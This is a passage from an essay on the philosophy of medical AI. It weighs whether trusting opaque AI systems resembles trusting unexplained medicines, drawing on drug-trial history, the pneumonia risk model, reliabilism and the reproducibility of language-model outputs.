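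| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The researchers could not explain the extra deaths, but they did not need an explanation to stop giving the drugs. They went on testing a third drug, moricizine, in higher-risk patients. They stopped that trial early as well, because too many patients died in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit was unlikely.

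The CARET researchers, who tested vitamin supplements, had even better grounds for optimism. People who eat a lot of fruit and vegetables containing beta-carotene get less lung cancer, and beta-carotene can neutralise molecules that damage DNA. Starting in the 1980s, the researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, or placebos, to about 18,000 smokers, former smokers and people who had worked with asbestos. They stopped the trial early, in 1996, because the people taking the supplements had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths.

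Surgeons relied on a mistaken mechanism for much longer. In the late nineteenth century the American surgeon William Halsted began treating breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He believed the cancer spread outwards in an orderly way, so removing more tissue would leave less cancer behind. His operation, the radical mastectomy, remained standard for most of a century. In 1971 Bernard Fisher and his colleagues began a trial that compared it with less drastic treatment. After 25 years, the women who had the radical operation had lived no longer on average than those who had less drastic treatment.

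In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors gave thousands of women with breast cancer extremely high doses of chemotherapy. Higher doses kill more cancer cells but also destroy the bone marrow, so doctors removed some marrow beforehand and put it back afterwards. In an American trial of women whose cancer had spread, reported in 2000, 32% of those given this treatment were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those given ordinary chemotherapy. The difference could have been due to chance, but the high-dose treatment was far more toxic and had no apparent benefit.

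The record of new drugs is a better guide than these famous failures to how often mechanisms mislead. Companies usually have some biological reason for developing a drug, yet only about one in ten drugs that enter human testing reaches the market, and about half of those that reach the last and largest trials fail there. Some fail for commercial reasons, but people who took new drugs based only on a good explanation would still usually be taking something that doesn't work or isn't safe enough.

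The explanations in these cases were mostly right but incomplete. The heart drugs did suppress extra beats, and high doses do kill more cancer cells, but survival also depends on everything else a treatment does to the body. A trial that counts deaths measures the combined result of all these effects, including any that nobody knows about.

### What a trial can't rule out

Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. It would be wrong to conclude that the drug never causes it. If it causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

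(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. For 3,000 people the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If 100 million people each take the drug once, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 cases of liver failure, even though the trials found none.

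The figure of 100,000 is an upper bound, and the real number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can mislead when used in further calculations, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. For instance, if a close chemical relative of the drug has caused liver failure, the absence of cases among 3,000 people is less reassuring.

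The rule also works only for harms that people would notice and blame on the drug. Heart attacks are common anyway, so a small increase could go unnoticed. Suppose 1% of patients would have one within a year without the drug, and 1.1% would with it. A trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, yet among 100 million patients the drug would cause 100,000 heart attacks a year.

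Applying a trial's results to the public also involves several assumptions:

- The product has to stay the same. In 2007 and 2008 a contaminant in batches of heparin, a long-established drug that prevents clots, caused severe reactions and some deaths. Decades of safe use were no guide to those batches. Bad batches also harm many people at once, while the rule of three, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out, requires independent events with a constant probability.
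- The patients have to be similar. Trials often leave out people who are pregnant, very old or taking several other drugs.
- The harm has to appear in time. A six-month trial cannot detect a cancer that takes ten years to develop.
- Being tested must not change how the subject responds. Patients may take their tablets more reliably in a trial, and expectations can affect how they feel, which is why researchers use placebos. But a liver breaks down a drug in the same way whether or not a regulator will read the results.

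Many trials include far fewer than 3,000 people. According to The Hospitalist's report on research by Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and their colleagues, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 patients can rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 330.

Downing and his colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of them had at least one important safety event after approval. There were 123 such events: 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label), 59 FDA safety announcements and three withdrawals. Events were more common among psychiatric drugs and among drugs that the FDA had approved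 on preliminary evidence or close to its deadline.

Later research on narrower groups of drugs has found similar problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 (69%) of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on preliminary evidence between 2011 and 2020. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing did not count. At most 23% of the drugs had a boxed warning, announcement or withdrawal, compared with 32% in Downing's study. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that drugs made from antibodies acquired new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year, usually after a milder warning about the same problem.

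These figures show that approval is provisional, though withdrawals are too rare to suggest that the FDA approves many drugs that nobody should take. People who take a new medicine rely partly on doctors to report harms and on the FDA to act on the reports.

### What a mechanism adds

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked the malformations to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it. Neither man knew how thalidomide harmed an embryo, but they didn't need to know that to end the disaster.

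A larger trial wouldn't have shown that thalidomide causes malformations unless it had included women in early pregnancy. Animal tests could also mislead, because mice and rats are largely resistant to these malformations.

Researchers took another half-century to find much of the explanation. In 2010 Hiroshi Handa's group in Tokyo showed that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In 2018 two other groups found that when thalidomide is attached, cereblon marks SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar malformations. These proteins are slightly different in mice, and thalidomide doesn't lead to the destruction of SALL4 there.

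This is useful because thalidomide and several related drugs now treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Chemists designing new drugs of this kind can test in a dish whether each one destroys human SALL4, and discard those that do. The test gives a clear warning without anyone having to give the drug to a pregnant woman, though passing it doesn't prove that a drug is safe in pregnancy, since other proteins may be involved.

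The allergy drug terfenadine, which went on sale in the United States in 1985, had a much rarer side effect, a dangerous heart rhythm. In 1990 doctors described a 39-year-old woman who had fainted from it while taking terfenadine with ketoconazole, a treatment for fungal infections. The liver normally converts almost all of a dose of terfenadine into another substance before it can reach the heart. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that does this, so terfenadine builds up in the blood.

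In 1996 researchers showed how the allergy medicine terfenadine can disturb the heart's rhythm. Heart muscle cells reset after each beat by letting potassium out through channels, including one called hERG. Terfenadine blocks hERG, which delays the reset and can set off a fatal rhythm. The explanation identified the patients most at risk, such as those with liver disease or those taking other drugs that block the enzyme that breaks down terfenadine. It also suggested a safer replacement, because the substance the liver makes from terfenadine relieves allergies without blocking hERG much. Companies now sell this substance, called fexofenadine, and terfenadine is no longer sold in the US.

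Drug companies routinely test new substances on hERG before giving them to anyone. This lets them detect a danger that might kill one patient in 100,000, which no ordinary trial could detect. The test sometimes gives false alarms, however. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG but rarely causes this rhythm, apparently because it also blocks a calcium channel, which offsets the effect.

Knowing how a drug works also helps doctors apply a trial's results to people who weren't in it. The FDA's draft says a company can sometimes rely on a drug's success in adults to show that it works in children, if the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are similar enough in both. Doctors who know only that a drug worked in a trial have less basis for predicting how it will affect a patient who differs from the participants. With lithium, they have to make up for this with caution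 and regular blood tests.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. This is now known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. It is appealing because a correlation may be due to chance, bias or a common cause, while a mechanism may be too weak to matter or may have effects that cancel out, as CAST showed.

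The main objection is that doctors have often established that a treatment works without knowing the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. About one mother in nine had died there in 1846, and by 1848 it was about one in eighty. Many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he had no mechanism they found plausible. If the thesis implies that they were right, it seems to set the wrong standard. Lithium is a modern example, since hardly any psychiatrist thinks its effect on bipolar disorder is unproven just because no one has explained it.

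Defenders of the thesis reply that doctors need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of what it is. A good trial can itself provide this evidence, because if the researchers have ruled out chance and bias, something in the patients' bodies must connect the tablet to the improvement. This reply answers the objection about lithium, but it also makes the thesis much less demanding, since a sufficiently good trial can then meet both conditions without a separate study of the mechanism.

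An odd experiment by the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici shows that the weaker version still matters. In 2000 he took the records of 3,393 patients who had had blood infections between 1990 and 1996, divided them at random into two groups and had someone say a short prayer for one group. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and the differences were statistically significant by the usual standard. Leibovici wanted to know whether readers would believe a study that looked sound but tested something their picture of the world ruled out.

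Hardly anyone concluded that prayer can shorten a fever that ended years earlier. The sensible explanation is luck, because everything we know about causes suggests that no mechanism could produce such an effect. The FDA's reasoning about drugs that seemed unlikely to work leads to the same conclusion about prayer, which is a more extreme case. Lithium, by contrast, enters the blood, reaches the brain and changes how nerve cells behave, so it could plausibly steady mood.

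## What is the argument that relying on opaque AI is nothing new?

The simplest form of the argument is that people have always used things before they could explain them, and opaque AI is only the latest example. The usual precedents are willow bark, which people took for fever long before chemists made aspirin; the oranges and lemons that the naval surgeon James Lind gave to sailors with scurvy in 1747; and steam engines, which pumped out mines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote the cardiologist Eric Topol, who says, "We already accept black boxes in medicine." His example is electroconvulsive therapy, which relieves severe depression although nobody knows how.

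### What the historical examples prove

These examples do show that it is sometimes right to rely on something unexplained. Anyone who always refused to would have let sailors die of scurvy until the 1930s, when biochemists identified vitamin C.

But people also relied for centuries on unexplained treatments that did harm. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years and gave them mercury for several hundred. Someone who mentions only willow bark and lemons is choosing examples after learning which treatments worked.

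Lind had a better reason to trust citrus fruit than doctors had to trust bleeding, because he had compared it with other remedies. He put twelve sailors with scurvy on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spiced paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty and the other was recovering well. The sample was tiny and Lind didn't assign the remedies at random, but the men given fruit did strikingly better than the others.

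The later history of scurvy supports the argument less well. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which seemed just as good because people assumed that the acid prevented scurvy. The Navy's lime juice contained much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out again on an Arctic expedition in 1875. Decades of success had justified relying on lemons, but without knowing why they worked, nobody could tell which changes were safe.

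Steam engines are a poor comparison for a different reason. Early engineers lacked a general theory of how much work they could get from heat, but they could watch the piston move and find a leaking valve. They could therefore explain most individual failures, which is hard to do with a neural network.

### London's argument

The argument in London's 2019 essay is much stronger than the historical version because he says when it is reasonable to do without an explanation. He was replying to people who want AI systems to meet the standard of a human consultant. The computer scientist William Swartout, for example, wrote in 1983 that a program giving medical advice must be able to explain what it is doing and justify it by sound medical principles.

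London does not number his premises, but they come to this:

1. People can get good results reliably without knowing why their methods work.
2. It is reasonable to expect experts to justify their decisions with causal explanations only in fields where they understand the causes well.
3. Doctors often don't understand the causes well, and many of their explanations have turned out to be wrong.
4. So in medicine, careful tests of whether something works are a better basis for trust than an account of why it should work.
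5. Opaque AI systems resemble many accepted treatments in the relevant ways.
6. Using a less accurate system when a more accurate one is available puts patients at risk.
7. Therefore, doctors may rely on an opaque system that tests have shown to be the most accurate option for a stated use, and a blanket requirement that medical AI be explainable is unjustified.

The first premise comes from Aristotle, who distinguished people with experience from people with theory. One man knows from experience that eating chicken keeps people healthy, but not why. Another knows that lean meat is healthy, but not which meats are lean. Aristotle thought the first man would do more good. Ideally, a person would know both that chicken is healthy and that it is healthy because it is lean. But when we can't have both kinds of knowledge, Aristotle preferred knowing the particular facts, and he warned against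 demanding an explanation in every subject alike.

London's example for the second premise is structural engineering. An engineer who designs a bridge knows which properties of the site and materials matter, can measure them, and can calculate how the bridge will behave under a given load. If the town council asks why a cheaper design would be inadequate, she can explain, and the council can challenge her explanation. Such explanations are valuable because they are based on a nearly complete account of what makes bridges stand or fall.

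Doctors are rarely in that position. London cites lithium, aspirin's early decades, and misleading theories such as the one behind the radical mastectomy. He also mentions the theory that clumps of the protein amyloid contribute to Alzheimer's disease. When he wrote, drug after drug based on it had failed. Two drugs that clear amyloid have since modestly slowed the disease in trials. This supports the theory, but trials were still needed to find out whether the drugs worked.

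The fifth premise is that opaque AI shares three features with ordinary medical practice. Its designers don't build in a theory of the disease, it finds associations rather than causes, and nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. London thinks doctors are in much the same position when they prescribe lithium or rely on their own clinical judgement. The philosopher Berman Chan disputes the comparison with lithium.

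The sixth premise is the moral part of the argument. If an opaque system detects more cancers than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss cancers it could have found. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect another benefit to make up for the loss.

### The limits London sets

People who cite London for the claim that AI needn't be explainable often leave out his conditions. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He says developers should try the system on several datasets from different places and find out where its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with current practice in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. Afterwards, hospitals should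 keep checking it as conditions change.

These conditions would be quite strict for the retinal network. A hospital could use it to estimate a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but not to estimate anything else, and would have to be careful with diseased eyes, on which the network did much worse. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults about anything has no stated use in London's sense, so his argument supports only the uses that someone has separately tested.

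London also warns against using a system's associations to decide how to treat people. One hospital model linked a negative test for cocaine with a higher chance of readmission. That link may help to predict readmissions, but it doesn't help doctors decide what to do about them.

### The pneumonia model

The main test case in this debate is a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks did best. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on the same measure that gave the retinal network 0.93. Logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77.

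The researchers also tried a program that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

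Nobody saw the neural network make this mistake, though people often say it did. The researchers inferred that it must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that, for instance by retraining the network without the asthmatics, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong with it. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight responsible and change it.

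Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a method that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It gives each patient a score:

risk score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Here b is the same for everyone, and each f is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how one fact about the patient raises or lowers the risk. A few terms like g cover pairs of facts. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so an extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, which would raise a 10% risk to at least 23%. Doctors can look at every curve and redraw or delete any that are wrong.

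The asthma curve again wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower it, which the researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. This is good evidence that the original researchers were right to worry about mistakes they hadn't found.

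An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed any of these problems. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so a model that rated asthmatics as low risk would have scored better for it. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) concluded that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before it is safe to use on patients, even if its score is excellent.

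London draws the opposite lesson. He says the network's data could be used to predict how likely a patient is to die given the care hospitals normally provide, and the network predicted this correctly. A hospital could have used those predictions to find patients who do badly under normal care and may need more. It would have been a mistake to use them to judge how likely a patient is to die if sent home. His solution is to work out which questions can be answered from the data, test the system on the exact decision it will inform, and use it for nothing else.

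He adds that readable models can also mislead, because people are tempted to treat a plausible association as a cause. Caruana and colleagues' curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggest that the first might be related to retirement and the second to how doctors treat the very old, but they admit that the second may just be a quirk of the model.

London and Caruana agree that no hospital should have used the network to send asthmatics home, but they disagree about how anyone would have discovered the danger. London is right that the error lay in applying the predictions to the wrong question, but the researchers found that error by reading a rule. London suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. This would work only if enough asthmatics had gone without such care, and few had.

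The trials London recommends might also have missed the problem. Suppose a hospital tries the network on 2,000 patients, of whom 200 would normally die. If 100 of the 2,000 have asthma, and sending them home raises their risk of dying from 5% to 15%, about ten more patients will die. Chance alone often changes the total by more than that. The researchers would detect the harm only if they counted asthmatics separately, and they would be much more likely to do so if they had seen the rule. Knowing terfenadine's mechanism helped doctors in the same way, because they could tell which patients to worry about.

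### Reliability without transparency

London relies on the idea that a good enough record can justify trusting a system nobody understands. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends this idea by building on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A child who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it's there because her eyesight is reliable, even if she has no idea how eyes work.

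Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version for computer simulations in 2018, called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma apply it to medicine with an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI reliably gets doses right. A run of correct answers isn't enough, because an unreliable system might have been lucky so far, and then there would be no reason to expect its next answers to be right. The staff need evidence that luck isn't the explanation, and Durán and Jongsma list four sources of it, which they call reliability indicators:

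- Verification and validation. Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis. They check whether the results reflect something real or depend on a questionable simplification in the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Other people have built and used systems by similar methods, and their record shows how far to trust those methods.
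- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense. Durán and Jongsma consider this the most important indicator in medicine.

A psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works could defend prescribing it with similar evidence: trials, results in different groups of patients, a long history of use and her colleagues' judgement.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't give people a reason to trust opaque AI. By transparency they mean a second program that shows people how the AI works, for example by highlighting parts of an image. But people then need a reason to believe that the second program describes the AI correctly, and if that program is opaque too, they face the same problem again.

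This is a strong objection to post hoc explanations, which approximate what a system did. It doesn't apply to the readable pneumonia model, because doctors see the same curves that produce the score and don't have to trust a second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on such models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but the pneumonia results give little support to that worry.

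Durán and Jongsma are also less opposed to transparency than their argument suggests. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later propose it as a further indicator and even call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In their *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that other philosophers' most common worry was about offering reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

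A familiar difficulty for reliabilism is that one process can be reliable or unreliable depending on how broadly we describe it. The retinal network, for example, has a higher success rate for healthy eyes than for diseased ones, and the rate may be lower still for smaller groups that nobody has measured. A doctor with a particular photograph has to decide which rate applies. Durán and Jongsma recognise part of this problem when they note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. Doctors face the same problem with lithium, since a trial's average result may not fit an individual patient.

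Even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups may accept the prediction and say that they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors may trust a reliable system's results but still have to weigh, with the patient or family, whether to act on them.

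In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues accept some of this but reply that in medicine it is not always easy to separate what to believe from what to do. Calling a system reliable involves a choice about which errors matter. A system that misses few cancers but raises many false alarms is more reliable for someone who mainly fears a missed cancer than for someone who mainly fears unnecessary surgery.

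### An analogy that suggests what to do

In August 2026 two philosophers at the University of Bristol asked what sort of comparison London is making. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on how scientists reason by analogy. The properties two things share are their positive analogy, and the properties they don't share are their negative analogy. People can use the shared properties to predict further similarities. For example, in 1785 Thomas Reid listed ways in which other planets resemble the Earth and thought it reasonable to suppose that they, too, have inhabitants.

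London's argument would be weak if it worked like Reid's. It would start from three similarities: medicine and AI both rely on associations, do without much theory, and are opaque. Since doctors can manage these problems in medicine with randomised trials, we would predict that developers can manage them in AI. But Ratti and Zuchowski point out that these similarities don't imply that trials will work. We know that trials work in medicine because people have used them successfully.

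They therefore propose that the analogy is "generative", meaning that it suggests a research strategy instead of predicting a fact. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who in the 1950s treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem in which four letters had to specify twenty amino acids. His solution was wrong, but the approach led other scientists to the right one. Such analogies can also fail. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin treated atoms as vortices, and physicists eventually gave up the idea.

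The strategy comes from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who argued that a drug is not a treatment by itself. It becomes one when people know the right dose and timing, which patients it suits and what results to expect. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to assemble similar information about an AI system, in what they call a "learning ensemble". It has three parts:

- the conditions under which the system works, including its training data, its equipment and the people who are able to use it
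- its measured performance, including its performance for different groups of patients and the reasons for choosing those measures
- its purpose, with evidence that its outputs actually serve that purpose

This information should show whether the system works where its developers tested it and help a new hospital judge whether its own conditions are similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski agree with London about the pneumonia case. They think proper documentation would have shown that predictions based on patients who had received intensive care couldn't guide decisions about whom to admit.

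Their account of the analogy is rather one-sided. They name three shared properties but don't list the differences, beyond saying that these prevent developers from copying medical procedures exactly. In a footnote, they consider one possible difference, that a drug's mechanism may seem easier to understand in principle than a neural network. They reply that a mechanism can involve millions of interacting parts, so perhaps nobody could fully grasp it either. They also leave out Hesse's third category, neutral analogy, which covers properties that may or may not turn out to be shared. Much of the dispute over AI and medicines is about such properties. For example, nobody can assume in advance that a successful test in one hospital predicts how software will perform in the next hospital as well as it would for a tablet.

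Ratti and Zuchowski also claim that their approach makes transparency redundant, but some of their own examples suggest otherwise. In 2020 researchers reported that a machine-learning system could identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. In 2023 another team showed that the results were invalid, partly because databases had mislabelled human DNA as microbial. One warning sign was that the system had picked out microbes never before found in people, including some from extreme environments. Noticing this required knowing which microbes the system was using. Their own scheme also includes explanation tools, because these can reveal that a system is relying on irrelevant parts of an image.

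### Defeating a ban is not enough

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that the comparison with medicines is a powerful reply to people who would ban opaque systems. But they point out that it doesn't show doctors should choose an opaque system over a readable one. A doctor who prescribes lithium may still prefer a drug she understands if it works nearly as well.

They give three reasons to doubt that accuracy should always come first. One is that doctors don't always need the most accurate system. In a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then examine themselves. For that job, being able to see why the tool marked an area may matter more than the tool always being right.

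An accurate system doesn't help patients unless doctors use it well. People often reject a computer's advice even after seeing it perform well, and Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that they do this more when the system seems opaque. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, and their choice of when to follow a system is no better than chance. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time but doctors follow it in only half of their cases, they will be right in 87.5% of cases. If a readable system is right 92% of the time and they follow it in 90% of cases, they will be right in 90.8%, so the less accurate system leads to better decisions.

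These numbers are invented, and the effect can be the opposite. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues reported experiments in which people estimated the prices of flats using a model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Whether a readable system leads to better decisions has to be tested for each use. London recommends something close to this, trials that measure benefits to patients, so the objection weakens the slogan that accuracy beats explanation more than it weakens his proposal.

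The third reason is that there may be no need to choose between accuracy and transparency. London says that Caruana and colleagues preferred less accurate but more transparent models. This is true of the decision in the 1990s, but the readable model of 2015 scored 0.857, slightly ahead of two opaque methods, which scored 0.846 and 0.849. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, describes the readable model as equal in accuracy to the best neural networks from the original project. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models often match opaque ones, and that anyone who wants to use a black box for important decisions should first show that no readable model does as well.

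Rudin's case is strongest when the data are facts that already mean something to a doctor, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. The retinal network starts from the brightness of thousands of pixels, and specialists can't say what distinguishes a man's retina from a woman's, so it is hard to know what a readable model would refer to. Rudin and a colleague cite successes with images too, but nobody can assume that an equally accurate readable model will always exist.

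When there isn't one, many patients may agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries, in which groups of ordinary people heard evidence and discussed it. Jury members were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

### What the argument depends on

London's case doesn't depend very much on the unexplained medicines. If someone discovered exactly how lithium works, the earlier trials would be no less convincing. People can also use opaque systems in fields that are well understood. If an opaque program had predicted the failure of thousands of bridges better than engineers' calculations, engineers would be foolish to ignore its warnings. Doctors' ignorance matters mainly because they often can't check a surprising prediction against a good theory, as engineers can.

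London's argument rests on the premise that less accurate systems harm patients, so it applies only where a readable model would be less accurate than an opaque one. If Rudin is right that readable models can usually match opaque ones, his argument usually gives hospitals no reason to choose an opaque one. It would still apply in full to images or language if she is wrong about those.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise, that opaque AI resembles accepted treatments in the ways that matter. Being atheoretical and opaque isn't a reason to trust anything, since bloodletting was opaque too. Lithium is trustworthy because researchers tested what doctors wanted to know, whether patients who take it stay well. An accuracy score usually shows only that a system's answers match the labels on a set of past cases, so the pneumonia network could have killed people despite its excellent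 score.

For an opaque AI system to be comparable to an unexplained medicine, researchers would have to test what happens to patients when doctors use the system. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients, though some groups have run trials since. London's argument therefore justifies relying on fewer systems than people who quote it usually suppose. It also assumes that patients are owed only this kind of evidence, which the history of lithium or lemons cannot establish.

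## Can an AI system's reasoning be reconstructed afterwards?

Suppose a hospital tests an opaque AI system in a proper trial, and patients do better when doctors use it. A man who nearly died at home after the system wrongly rated him as low risk may still want to know why it did, and he can't learn that from the trial. Many people think the real difference between AI and medicines is that nobody can reconstruct the reasoning behind a particular AI output, even with complete records.

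Amodei, who works in the AI industry, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when an AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose some words over others, or why a usually accurate system made a mistake.

The claim is hardest to answer when no evidence is missing. If an aircraft crashes and its flight recorder burns, investigators can't explain the crash because they have lost the data. But when an AI system misses a tumour, its makers may have the scan, the weights and every number the system computed, and still be unable to explain the error to the patient.

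Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, similarly says that in medicine it is "at times practically impossible" to trace how an AI system selects, weighs and combines features. He then considers the reply that doctors already use drugs they can't explain, which he calls the "proof is in the pudding" argument.

But his answer has little to do with tracing. He argues that a drug's mechanism stays the same even if nobody knows it, while an AI system's may change. Developers fix the weights of a "locked" system after training, but an "adaptive" system keeps changing its weights as new data arrive, even after regulatory approval. Even a locked system might search different databases from one day to the next. These are good reasons to doubt whether an old test still applies. But the objection would largely not apply to a locked system with fixed data sources, even though its answers would be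 no easier to explain.

Stier also distinguishes between showing that a system works for a population and showing that it works for a particular patient, who has never been treated on its advice. He thinks the difference matters little when people understand the mechanism and a great deal when they know nothing about it. If he is right, the difference also matters for lithium, because doctors can't predict which patients it will help.

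Stier comes closer to the problem of reconstruction when he discusses doctors who have the final say over an AI system's recommendation. Some philosophers think such doctors can adapt the recommendation to the patient. Stier replies that they can't do this properly without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose a system recommends a low dose for a woman with weak kidneys. Her doctor needs a case explanation to know whether the system has already allowed for her kidneys. If it has, the doctor should leave the dose alone. Otherwise, the doctor may need to lower it further.

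### Running the computation again

Replay means running the same computation again and recording every intermediate number. For the retinal network this is fairly easy. Someone has to save the photograph, the weights and the program. A language model, the kind of AI system that writes text, needs a longer list:

- the exact version of the weights and the program
- the whole input, including any instructions that the company adds and any documents that the system fetched
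- the settings and random numbers that determined the choice of each word
- the type of computer chip and the order in which it did the calculations

The random numbers matter because a language model doesn't produce one fixed reply. It gives every possible next word a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

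The software then draws a word at random according to these probabilities. The setting T, called the temperature, controls how often it picks lower-scoring words. If there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance when T is 1 and an 88% chance when T is 0.5. As T approaches zero, the software picks the word with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer.

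Running a language model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still affects the last ones. When two words have almost equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then be different.

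Horace He and his colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began identically, but then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The answers varied mainly because the software processes several users' questions together, and the number of questions in the group affects the order of the additions. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system at the time. When the team rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the software ran more slowly.

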